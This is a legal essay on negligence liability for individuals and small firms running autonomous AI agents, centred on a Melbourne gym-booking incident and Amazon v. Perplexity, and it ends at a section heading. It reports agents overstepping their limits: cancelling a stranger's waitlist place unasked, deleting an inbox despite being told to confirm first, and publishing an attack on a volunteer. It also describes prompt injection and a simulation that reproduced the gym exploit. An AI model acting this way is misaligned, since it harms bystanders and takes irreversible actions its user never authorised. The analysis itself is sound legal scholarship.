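# Reasonable care when ordinary people and small firms run autonomous AI agents

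## What agents do and what negligence law asks

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through software, such as by sending messages or changing files, to reach a goal its user sets. Since late 2025, free software has let people with no programming background run an agent at home or in a firm of two or three people, often with access to their email, calendar, files and payment details. The user is the individual or small firm that sets up and runs the agent. The provider is the company or project that supplies the model or the agent software.

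People harmed by somebody else's agent will most likely rely on the law of negligence, which makes a person pay for harm caused by taking less care than a reasonable person would have. Negligence is part of tort law, the branch of private law that compensates people for wrongs even if they have no contract with the wrongdoer. A negligence claim doesn't require a special statute on AI. English and American judges developed the law case by case, and much of its vocabulary for describing how careful someone had to be comes from two old cases, one about a haystack and one about a barge.

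### How a personal agent works

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, illustrates the step from chatbot to agent with an example in which a chatbot names the best train from Paris to London and an agent books the ticket. Suppose the user asks for that ticket in a WhatsApp message and sets a limit of 100 euros. The agent software on the user's computer combines the message with standing instructions, notes from earlier sessions, a list of the available tools and the conversation so far. It then sends all of this text to a large language model, usually on a provider's servers.

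The model cannot open a website or spend money. According to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, it can return either a reply in words or a structured request to run a particular tool with particular settings. Here the model returns a request to open the railway's website and search for Friday's trains. The software carries out the request and sends the list of fares back to the model, which then returns separate requests to log in, select a train and pay. The log-in succeeds because the software holds the user's credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that let whoever holds them act in an account. To the railway, the sale looks like any other purchase from that account. *ClawMobile* (2026), a paper on smartphone agents, describes the loop as normally ending when the model returns text without a tool request.

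The best-known agent of this kind is OpenClaw, open-source software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger began as a weekend project in November 2025. He renamed it twice within about two months, according to OpenClaw's launch post. By 15 February 2026 it had 196,000 stars, or public bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to the developer Simon Willison (2026). A non-profit foundation now looks after the software. Figures for actual use are harder to trust. In mid-2026 the foundation reported 4.5 million new agents a week, while a Fast Company profile from June, listed on OpenClaw's *Press* page, reported half a million systems running the software.

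An agent can keep running long after its user has stopped watching. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* documentation gives 48 hours as the default limit on a single run, and users can schedule tasks that start by themselves. Whatever a tool returns enters the same stream of text as the user's instructions, so an agent can mistake text in a web page, email or file for an instruction from the user. This is called prompt injection, and OpenClaw's launch post described it as an unsolved problem across the industry. A stranger's text can also enter through skills, which are add-on files of instructions or code that teach an agent a task.

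### The four elements of negligence

In American law, a negligence claimant must prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, harm, and a causal link between the breach and the harm (Herbosch, *Liability for AI Agents*, 2025). English courts require the same elements. The injured party generally bears the burden of proof, but courts or lawmakers sometimes ease it where fault is technically hard to prove, according to *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface.

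Duty concerns whether the law required the defendant to take care toward the claimant. Drivers owe a duty to other road users and doctors owe one to their patients, and using an AI system does not remove it. Outside such familiar relationships, Herbosch warns that people who deploy agents may not always owe a duty. For example, it is less certain that a private person owes a duty to strangers when using an agent to email them or fill in forms on their websites.

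A defendant breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, which is the level of care a court requires in the circumstances. The breach must also have caused the damage. A user who gave an agent far too much access was careless, but that carelessness did not cause the loss if a fault in the provider's software would have caused the same loss even under the tightest settings.

Proving what an agent did may be easier than it sounds. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis*, installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine and compared images of the disk before and after each action. They found most of the evidence in one hidden folder, including stored credentials and transcripts that record the conversation, every tool call and the model's reasoning traces. An investigator with the disk can compare what the user asked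 for with what the agent did. Rerunning the task is less useful because the same instruction may produce different actions. Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article for actuaries, calls the audit trail thin. That is hard to reconcile with these transcripts, although a claimant without access to the user's computer may well find the trail thin.

The harm must also be of a kind the law recognises. Physical injury and property damage qualify, but pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's person or property, often does not. Herbosch notes that American negligence law sometimes limits recovery for it, and English courts are also wary of allowing it. Agents that work through websites and inboxes tend to cause people to lose money or opportunities, so this limit could defeat many claims against users before a court considers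 what precautions they took. Interface gives the example of earnings lost through a missed job opportunity.

### The reasonable person

The standard for breach comes from *Vaughan v. Menlove*, which the English Court of Common Pleas decided in 1837. Menlove had built a hayrick near the boundary of his land, and people worried that the condition of the hay could lead to a fire. They warned him repeatedly over five weeks. His stock was insured, and when someone advised him to take the rick down, he said "he would chance it." He did make a chimney through the hay as a precaution, but the rick burst into flames anyway, perhaps because of the chimney. The fire spread through his barn and stables to two cottages in which Vaughan had an interest.

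Menlove's lawyer argued that the jury should have considered only whether his client had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, and that a man should not be liable for "the misfortune of not possessing the highest order of intelligence." Chief Justice Tindal disagreed, saying that liability based on each person's judgment would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual", and the court held Menlove to the caution of a man of ordinary prudence. Lawyers call this an objective standard because it depends on what a reasonable person would do, not on the defendant's own ability.

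Under this rule, a user who honestly did not understand how much access an agent had must meet the same standard as one who did. Warnings also matter. Menlove had been warned for five weeks, and Mr Justice Park thought that the only reason to alter the verdict after that would be to increase the damages. In early 2026, one of OpenClaw's maintainers warned on the project's chat server that the software is far too dangerous for people who cannot work a command line. A user who read that and carried on would be in a position much like Menlove's. Menlove's chimney did not help him either, so a precaution that fails to address the danger may not help much in court.

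Commentators disagree about whether this reasoning applies to software whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. In negligence, harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person would have expected harm of that kind. Interface argues that the unpredictability of agents may often make the harm they do unforeseeable, and Krook sets out a similar argument that users cannot answer for what they could not predict. Herbosch finds this unconvincing for current systems, and Menlove's case supports that view. Nobody could have predicted exactly when the hayrick would ignite, but Tindal treated Menlove as the cause of the fire as much as if he had put a candle to it, since everyone knew that badly stacked hay can burn. He added the example of a chemist who leaves together ingredients that are harmless singly but liable to ignite in combination. Connecting an agent to a mailbox, a web browser and a payment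 card is a fair modern equivalent, because anyone who does so can expect an unwanted message or purchase sooner or later, even without knowing which. Foreseeability is much more debatable for stranger outcomes, such as an agent hiring a person through an online labour platform to commit what turns out to be a crime, which is Krook's main subject.

### The Hand formula

Ordinary prudence is a loose standard, and Judge Learned Hand (1947) made it more definite in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. In January 1944 a tug's crew was moving barges at a crowded pier in New York Harbor when the barge Anna C broke loose. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller punctured the barge, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak because the barge's attendant had gone ashore twenty-one hours before it broke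 loose. Hand, a federal appeals judge, had to decide whether the company responsible for the barge had been careless in leaving it unattended.

He answered that the duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent when

B < P × L

that is, when the precaution costs less than the harm multiplied by its likelihood. If a precaution would remove only part of the risk, the fair comparison is with that part. Hand stressed that P and L change with time and place, so that a storm or a busy harbour calls for more care. An agent that can only read a calendar and one that can spend money on any website differ in the same way. He took a broad view of burden, too: the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". For an agent, B includes the hour it takes to set up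 a separate account for it, and also the convenience a user gives up by having to confirm every step.

Courts treat the formula as a guide rather than a calculation. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand put no figures into it and held only that the company should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, absent an excuse. Seven years earlier, in *Conway v. O'Brien*, he had explained that nobody can quantify the three factors in practice, because weighing them takes a judgment of value. Wright goes further in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, finding that American courts seldom mention the test and that it almost never explains their decisions. By Wright's count, Hand raised it in only eleven opinions, between 1938 and 1949, and applied it in none of them. In Wright's account, judges look instead to the rights of the people involved and the relationships between them.

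Some academics defend the formula because it separates due care from whatever people in a trade happen to do. This is an advantage with personal agents, which are too new to have settled customs. Interface lists industry standards, research and official guidance among the sources courts also consult, and notes that courts' view of reasonable care changes as knowledge of a product's risks improves.

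### Liability without carelessness, and harm to oneself

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities. Herbosch opposes it for people who deploy agents, arguing that it is too inflexible, and would instead have their duty of care rise with their ability to understand the agent and its limits. Interface would shift more of the burden to developers as an agent becomes more autonomous and its user loses control. Interface's proposal fits a sealed product better than it fits OpenClaw, where the user decides how much the agent may do alone.

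Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's wrong because of their relationship, as when an employer is liable for an employee's wrong. The word "agent" may suggest that users are liable for AI agents in the same way, since in ordinary legal usage an agent is a person who acts for someone else. But as Li points out, an AI agent is not a legal person in any jurisdiction, so it cannot commit a wrong for which its user could be vicariously liable. In Li's view, the law attributes the AI agent's actions directly to its owner. Even if courts accept this, a judge in a negligence case who regards a deletion as the user's own act must still decide whether the user was careless.

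A user can be liable in negligence only if somebody else came to harm, such as a client whose documents were in a deleted inbox or, as in a case from Melbourne, a stranger on a gym's waiting list. Li recounts how OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs, in February 2026. However careful or careless the set-up, the loss of her own email breached no duty to anyone else. Carelessness towards one's own property can still matter when the owner sues another party. In *Carroll Towing*, because its attendant was absent, the company could recover only two thirds of its loss from the sinking, one third from each of the two other firms at fault. A user who sues a provider over lost files might have their damages reduced in the same way.

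### Court decisions so far

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided a negligence claim against a private person over something an AI agent did. Li's article, from mid-2026, cites no such ruling. The one court case it discusses is *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California ruled in July 2024 that a hiring discrimination claim could proceed against a company that makes recruitment software. Krook wrote in March 2026 that the legal system had not yet answered the questions agents raise about oversight and accountability.

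The closest decision on negligence is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which Herbosch cites. A British Columbia tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after its website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares. The duty of care was easy to find because the airline had a commercial relationship with the customer, and the chatbot only provided information. A duty would be harder to establish against a household whose agent deleted a stranger's data. Small claims often end in settlements or unpublished judgments, so a ruling against a private user could already exist without having reached the legal literature.

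## The Melbourne gym booking: an agent removes a stranger from a waiting list

In April 2026 an AI agent in Melbourne removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class while working for a man who wanted a place. ABC News, Australia's national broadcaster, reported the case on 10 August as possibly the country's first known autonomous cyber attack. The loss was tiny, but the case is a good test of negligence law because the user made an everyday request, the agent did something he had not asked for, and the person who lost out had never dealt with him.

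### The booking and the removal

The user was Andrew Bird, who works for Affinda, an Australian company that sells AI products to other businesses. Popular classes at his gym filled up fast, so he had OpenClaw, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, book them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* gives the date as 30 April 2026.

Bird first asked the agent for a place in a morning class. Within minutes it reported that it could book classes for him weeks or months (accounts vary) further ahead than the gym allowed. According to Cyber Daily, this made him suspicious. He was fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it had tried cancelling the reservation of the person in first place, that the cancellation had gone through, and that Bird was now third.

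Bird told the agent to undo the change. It replied over WhatsApp at 8.48 that evening that it could not, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*. The gym's software stopped members from making bookings or joining lists in somebody else's name, but it did not check that the person cancelling a reservation held it. The agent could therefore remove a stranger from the list but not put them back, and the removed member would have to rejoin at the end.

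Bird then had the agent email the software's supplier about the flaw. It sent him a draft for approval, and he replied "Yeah, send it." The supplier told ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters. Nobody appears to have told the removed member what had happened.

Nearly all of this comes from Bird himself. He wrote in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, an essay he has reportedly since deleted, that the agent could cancel other members' reservations, but not that it had cancelled one. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, noted that many people were sceptical because Bird's employer sells AI. The security firm Aikido later saw an agent do the same things in a simulation, so the story is at least plausible.

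### Did the removal come before or after the request?

ABC's report doesn't make clear whether the agent removed the other gym-goer before or after Bird asked about moving to the top of the list. In the passage quoted by Schneier (2026), in *AI Genie in the Wild*, the agent replies that it "had kicked another gym-goer off the list" while testing its capabilities. This places the removal before the reply, but not necessarily before the question. The Next Web takes ABC to mean that it came before the question, and Men's Fitness also writes that the agent had "already" cancelled the reservation. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), Information Age and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) put the removal after the question.

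The agent's message is slight evidence for the later timing, because it presents the removal as progress up the list, which Bird had just asked about. The transcripts that OpenClaw stores on the user's computer would probably show which timing is correct.

Bird is more to blame if the removal came after his request. Gyms don't offer members a way to jump from fourth place to first, so the agent could only do what he asked by getting round the rules and disadvantaging the people ahead of him. The security researcher Florian Roth similarly argued on X that it was misleading to describe the agent as running loose when Bird had asked for something no legitimate feature allowed. By the time he asked, Bird also knew that the agent had found a way past one of the gym's limits.

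If the agent removed the other member before its user asked, the user had requested only a class. His fault would then lie only in how he had set the agent up and how closely he watched it. As Sharma (2026) points out in *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot*, he never told the agent to remove anybody, whatever the order of events.

### Duty to a fellow gym member

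Herbosch's doubt about whether private users owe a duty to strangers applies here. Bird and the removed member had no connection beyond their gym, and losing a place in a class is at most pure economic loss.

Australian courts do sometimes recognise a duty to prevent that kind of loss. In *Perre v Apand* (1999), a company supplied diseased seed potatoes to a farm in South Australia. Neighbouring growers had healthy crops, but quarantine rules stopped them selling in Western Australia because they were too close to the outbreak. The High Court held that the company owed them a duty of care. The growers were a limited group whom the company could have identified, and they had no way to protect themselves.

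Only three members were ahead of Bird on the waiting list, an even smaller group, and none of them could have guarded against a cancellation they knew nothing about. But the potato growers lost a valuable export trade, and a judge may well hesitate to create a duty over places in an exercise class. The argument for a duty would be much stronger if an agent cancelled a stranger's hospital appointment.

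### The missing precaution

The most obvious omission was an approval prompt, a request that the user confirm an action before the agent takes it. Tighter access would have helped less than one might expect, because the agent needed only an ordinary member's login to book classes, and the flaw in the gym's software gave that login control over other members' reservations.

Answering an approval request would have taken Bird very little effort. When the agent asked him to approve the email to the supplier, he answered in three words. His attempt to reverse the removal suggests that he would have refused permission if the agent had asked first. This helps to show that the lack of an approval prompt caused the removal.

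A written instruction takes even less effort but gives weaker protection. The technology journalist Graham Barlow now ends every agent prompt by telling the agent to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to take no irreversible action without asking. But an agent may ignore such an instruction: OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting (ForkLog, *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails*). An approval step that the software enforces is safer than one that depends on the model following instructions. The day after ABC's report, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised individuals to review and approve their agents' actions, particularly where other users might be involved.

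If the removal came after Bird's request, he also missed a precaution that takes no technical skill. When the agent reported that it could get past the booking limit, he could have told it to stop and keep to the gym's rules. Afterwards, he could have asked the gym to restore the other member's place. The email to the supplier dealt with the flaw but not with the member's lost place.

How much care the law would demand depends on the stakes. Victoria's Wrongs Act 1958 tells courts to consider the probability of harm, its likely seriousness, the burden of precautions and the social value of the activity, which is close to Hand's formula. Suppose that a place in a class is worth 30 Australian dollars, that one booking system in ten has a flaw like this one, and that an agent would exploit it against another member a fifth of the time, the rate in Aikido's simulation. Then

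P × L = 0.1 × 0.2 × 30 = 0.60 dollars.

Sixty cents justifies a few seconds spent on a confirmation, but not an evening of technical work. The first two figures are guesses, though, and the calculation leaves out every other harm the precaution would prevent. An approval prompt that stops an agent from cancelling a stranger's class might also stop it from sending a damaging email later, so a court should weigh the burden of the prompt against all those risks together.

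### Is a lost place damage?

The removed member may have lost nothing that a court could measure. Even the first person on a waiting list gets into the class only if somebody drops out, and if nobody did, the member would have missed it anyway.

Courts can award damages for a lost chance. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), the English Court of Appeal upheld £100 in damages for a woman who lost the chance to compete with 49 other finalists for twelve acting jobs. But she had a contract with the theatre manager who ran the competition. The gym member has a contract with the gym and none with Bird, so any claim over the missed class would more naturally be against the gym.

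The OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, describes the harm as the denial of fair access. Queue-jumping is objectionable because it is unfair, but negligence law does not usually compensate people for unfairness or annoyance alone. A negligence claim against Bird would therefore probably fail for lack of damage, even if a court found that he owed a duty and had been careless. The damage requirement would be easier to meet if an agent cancelled a stranger's flight, because the passenger would have to buy a new ticket.

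### Could a user have foreseen this?

Bird's best defence is that nobody could have guessed what the agent would do. He asked it to book a class, and it found a flaw that the software's supplier had apparently missed and tried it on a real person. Niusha Shafiabady, head of IT at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that an agent built on OpenClaw can easily use "methods the user never anticipated". Bird could add that he expected the model to refuse. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told the magazine that the latest models from the leading laboratories usually reject this sort of behaviour.

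In negligence law, the defendant needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not the way it comes about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a Scottish case, Post Office workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the resulting explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

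*The Wagon Mound* (1961), an appeal from New South Wales, shows the limit of this reasoning. Oil from a ship spread across part of Sydney Harbour, caught fire and damaged a wharf. The Privy Council in London, then Australia's highest court of appeal, held that the shipowner's side was not liable for the fire, because a reasonable person would have expected the oil to foul the wharf but not to burn on water.

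Much therefore depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. Hardly any gym-goer could foresee that an agent would exploit a missing ownership check in a booking system. But if the harm is described as an agent doing something unwanted, almost everything an agent does becomes foreseeable and the test excludes nothing. A fairer description, between these two, is that an agent trying to secure something scarce for its user interferes with another person's claim to it.

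On that description, it matters a great deal whether the agent removed the stranger before or after Bird asked about the waiting list. Nobody can move from fourth place to first without three other people ending up further back. If Bird asked first, his request already involved a setback for someone ahead of him, and only the form it took was a surprise. If the removal came first, any argument that it was foreseeable has to rely on what people already knew about agents.

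By April 2026, the risks of AI agents had been publicly reported several times. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, its system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, warned that the model could be "overly agentic" and take risky actions without asking permission. A week later Fortune (2026) told general readers that OpenClaw was showing "just how reckless AI agents can get". Also in February, Tom's Hardware reported, an OpenClaw agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its code for the Matplotlib software library. Willison responded by asking people who ran such agents not to let them do this. In March Krebs on Security (2026) described OpenClaw as designed to take the initiative on its user's behalf.

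Together, these reports gave public notice that the software might act without permission and harm strangers, although none of them involved a waiting list and few ordinary users read system cards. A reasonable person about to give such an agent a login would have come across some of this while learning how to install it.

Aikido's simulation gives a rough idea of how likely this is. TechRepublic reports that the firm built an imitation gym site with both flaws and ran ten conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 through an April version of OpenClaw. The agent broke the booking limit in nine runs, five times after the user's first message. In two runs it also cancelled another member's reservation, although nobody had told it to exploit a weakness. With only ten runs, the true cancellation rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent. Aikido ran the model without extended reasoning, and the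 researchers thought it would have refused more often with it.

Even a figure near the bottom of that range matters legally. In *Wyong Shire Council v Shirt* (1980), the High Court of Australia held that an unlikely risk can still be foreseeable, provided it is not far-fetched or fanciful. Victoria's Wrongs Act now adds that the risk must not be insignificant. The risk that an agent will break a booking limit probably meets these tests. The risk that it will remove another member meets them less clearly, because that also depended on the gym's software being so badly secured.

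### The same request after August 2026

A court judges foreseeability by what a reasonable person would have known at the time, so it could not hold Aikido's results from 25 August against somebody who acted in April. A user who makes the same request now has a weaker argument that the result was unforeseeable, because dozens of outlets covered the gym case within a day. In the same few weeks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their own models had broken into other organisations' systems. Anyone who searches for OpenClaw before installing it is likely to find such stories.

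Doubting Bird's account of the gym incident does little to excuse later users. People can have a duty to act on a warning before anyone has proved it right, as Menlove should have when his neighbours warned him about his hayrick. A better argument is that newer models refuse more often. A user who had checked this for their model could reasonably claim that harm had become less likely, but that would hardly excuse asking an agent to move them to the front of a queue and then leaving it unsupervised.

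The August reports make it hard for people who choose to run an agent to argue that interference with other people's bookings was unforeseeable. Not everyone will have seen the reports, and most people have never used an agent, according to a WIRED article cited by The Next Web, but the standard of care concerns those who choose to run one.

### A user who works in the AI industry

Lack of skill does not lower the standard of care, but extra knowledge can raise what the law expects. Under Victoria's Wrongs Act, a risk is foreseeable if the defendant knew or ought to have known of it, and the court asks what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have done. A user who builds or sells AI products will find it hard to plead ignorance of things that people in the industry discuss every day.

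In his essay, Bird referred to an earlier piece he had written on desktop agents and explained that they usually need "fairly generous permissions" to be really useful. He called this a trade-off and thought it worth making. A court would not need to ask whether he had read Fortune. He was booking a gym class in his own time, so the court would probably not hold him to the standard of a consultant advising a client, but it could consider what he actually knew.

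He told ABC that the incident was "a warning signal to use it responsibly". If his agent removed another stranger after that, he could no longer say he had never considered that it might do so.

### How the fault is shared

An AI agent cannot be liable, but Hayden Delaney, a technology partner at the law firm Thomsons, told ABC that the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model or the operator of the vulnerable system might be. Delaney thought that people who act recklessly and firms whose services turn out to be defective might be liable under existing Australian law. The outcome would depend on what the user had authorised, which risks people could reasonably anticipate, and whether the conduct took place in trade or commerce.

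That last condition makes small firms more exposed than households, because important parts of Australian consumer law apply only to conduct in trade or commerce. The law firm Mallesons expects Australian organisations to be liable in many cases for what their agents do, including for negligence. Liability under anti-hacking law is a separate question.

The booking software's supplier looks most clearly at fault. According to TechRepublic, the missing check falls into the category that the security organisation OWASP ranked first in its 2023 list of risks for this type of software. The supplier could have protected every member with a single fix. Barlow argued that the gym's system should never have been so easy to break, and Shafiabady called such fragile infrastructure the "real risk". Still, a weakness in someone else's system does not normally excuse a person whose carelessness helped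 to exploit it.

Anthropic's model chose to test the cancellation on a real member. The warning in the model's system card shows that Anthropic knew of this tendency, but it also lets the company argue that users had notice. Shafiabady criticised OpenClaw for giving models tools and access without strong guardrails. Steinberger replied that the same thing could happen with any agent software. That may well be true, but it does not explain why OpenClaw let the cancellation through without Bird's approval.

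Commentators disagreed about the user's role. Unlike Roth, Lawrence Bonk pointed out in Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* that bookings are the standard demonstration of what agents can do, and asked whether Bird was supposed to specify that he wanted a class without any hacking. Bill Simpson-Young, chief executive of the Gradient Institute, an Australian AI safety organisation, also expected harm to result from quite innocent requests. Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio attributed the incident to the user's goal, the agent's autonomy and the gym software's broken checks, and wanted safeguards against each.

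When several careless parties cause economic loss or property damage, Victoria's Wrongs Act generally limits each of them to paying for its own share of the responsibility. Suppose the removed member proved a loss of 30 dollars, and a court put 60 percent of the responsibility on the supplier, 20 percent on Bird and 20 percent on the makers of the model and the agent software. Bird would owe 6 dollars. If the court found that the removal followed his request to move up, it might double his share, and he would owe 12 dollars. The court generally considers only parties to the case, so a user who wants a supplier or provider to bear some of the blame has to bring that company into the proceedings.

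In personal injury claims, by contrast, an injured person can usually recover the full amount from any one of the parties at fault, who must then seek contributions from the others. This rule is harsher for users, because one careless person could have to pay for everyone's mistakes and then sue a distant software company to get some of the money back.

Under comparative fault, which Australian and English lawyers call contributory negligence, a court reduces a claimant's damages if the claimant was partly to blame. The removed gym member did nothing careless, so a court would not reduce their damages. If the software supplier sued Bird for the cost of repairing its booking records, a court would reduce its damages by a large amount, because its own missing check made the damage possible.

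Pressure to shift more of the burden to developers has grown since the gym case. In November 2026 the Australian Information Security Association called for stronger legal accountability for AI developers whose systems cause harm (Mitchell, 2026, *Australia urged to hold AI developers liable for harm*). It was responding to a government review that followed an experimental OpenAI agent's breach of a Services Australia system.

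## Amazon v. Perplexity: whether the law treats the user as the one who acts

The first big American lawsuit over a consumer agent was about hacking, not carelessness. Anti-hacking law applies to people who enter computers without the right to do so, so the judges had to decide who enters a website when an agent logs in. On 4 August 2026, in *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI*, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, held that the user is the one who enters. No federal appeals court had ruled on the question before, according to *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Wilson Sonsini.

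### The dispute and the injunction

Perplexity is an AI company whose web browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer like Google Chrome. Comet has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can find and buy goods on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026). Amazon (2025) gave its version of what followed in a letter to Perplexity. In early August 2025, Amazon noticed that the agent was in use and presenting itself as Chrome, and asked Perplexity to make the agent identify itself. Perplexity refused. Amazon blocked the agent, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that bypassed the block.

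Much of the dispute concerned the user-agent string, a line of text that tells a website which browser is visiting. A distinct string for the Assistant would have let Amazon recognise and block it.

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law. The CFAA is a criminal statute that also lets victims sue. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* lists what Amazon had to prove: that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond its authorisation, obtained information from a protected computer (in practice, almost any computer on the internet), and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

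On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, a federal trial judge in California, granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order barring the Assistant from Amazon until the case was decided. She thought the question was close. She relied mainly on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a case about a company that used Facebook members' accounts with their consent. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that a platform may withdraw a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their credentials. On that view, shoppers' permission could not authorize Perplexity's access once Amazon had refused it. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the appeals court suspended the injunction on 17 March, before it took effect.

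### Why the court chose the user

The three appeal judges began with the word "access". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had interpreted it as entering a computer system or a particular part of one. The judges therefore asked who had entered Amazon's system.

The judges first traced the messages between the shopper's computer, Amazon and Perplexity. When a shopper asks the Assistant for a kettle, the browser on the shopper's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, such as which button to click. The Assistant clicks the button, and the browser contacts Amazon again. Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's. For this account, the judges relied on a brief from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and others. EFF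 reported that the judges thought the brief described the system "most clearly".

The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and federal law defines that word to cover individuals and organisations. The judges wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They held that the shopper used this tool to enter Amazon's site, and that Perplexity did not enter it merely by receiving screenshots and returning instructions.

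*Power Ventures* did not change their minds, because the earlier court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and mostly discussed whether it had permission. Power's own systems had also caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a member's computer.

The judges also drew support from the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had hacked Amazon, shoppers who sent the Assistant there might have been its accomplices, and the judges doubted that Congress meant to expose them to prosecution. Amazon's claim under California law failed along with the federal one. The state law defines access more broadly, but it too is aimed at the person who accesses a computer or causes the access.

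The weakest step is from calling the Assistant a tool to saying that the shopper is the one who uses it. A shopper may type a single sentence, and Perplexity's servers then choose every click. Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026) reports that Perplexity compared this to the Safari browser filling in a saved address at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had likened the Assistant to an efficient human shopper. The judges did not choose between these comparisons. A trade group, the Software & Information Industry Association, later complained that they had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). Both the shopper and Perplexity contribute to each click, and the court in effect picked the shopper, whose computer sends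 it to Amazon.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case on 18 August (Yona, 2026). It argued that website owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions" by agents (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Because the appeal concerned only a temporary order, the judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the judges about its servers (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). If Amazon proves this, the trial court may have to reconsider who accessed the site.

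### Agents on a provider's servers and more autonomous agents

Many agents don't work through the user's own browser. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, carries out tasks on its own virtual computer (Wu 2026, *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*). In that case, the provider's machine does communicate with the website, so the court's main reason for choosing the user no longer applies. The judges expressly left open whether a provider might control an agent in a way that means the provider itself enters the site.

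OpenClaw on a home computer is much closer to Comet, because the software that logs in and clicks runs on the user's machine. Users who run OpenClaw on a rented server are probably in the same position, since they still control the machine. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents visit. Providers who follow this advice will move more of the activity to users' machines, which makes courts more likely to treat the user as the one who acts.

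Wu considers the location of the software a poor test, because providers are already moving agents to their own servers, and would instead ask whose task the agent was carrying out. If it was the user's, the provider should normally share the user's right to be on the site. A provider that used the session for its own commercial project would lose that protection. This test is sensible for disputes between platforms and providers, but it is less useful when an agent goes wrong, because an agent that misreads its task and opens a stranger's records may not be serving anyone's purposes.

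Older cases on other technology support both answers. In comments that follow McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman recalls the Cablevision case, in which a court held that customers who pressed the button on a remote video recording service made the copies themselves. That favours treating the user as the one who acts, even when someone else owns the machine. But in 2007 Ticketmaster won a case against RMG, which, as Goldman understands the facts, supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce seats and helped them run it. Goldman expects courts to be inconsistent about how much help makes a supplier the legally relevant actor.

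The judges noted that the Assistant could not operate wholly independently, and Cooley thinks a more autonomous agent might lead to a different result. An OpenClaw agent that starts a scheduled task while its user is asleep clicks with much less human direction. But nobody else gains more control over it as a result. The developers of open-source software may not know that a particular agent is running, so it is hard to see who acts if the user does not.

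### Why accessing a site is not enough for hacking

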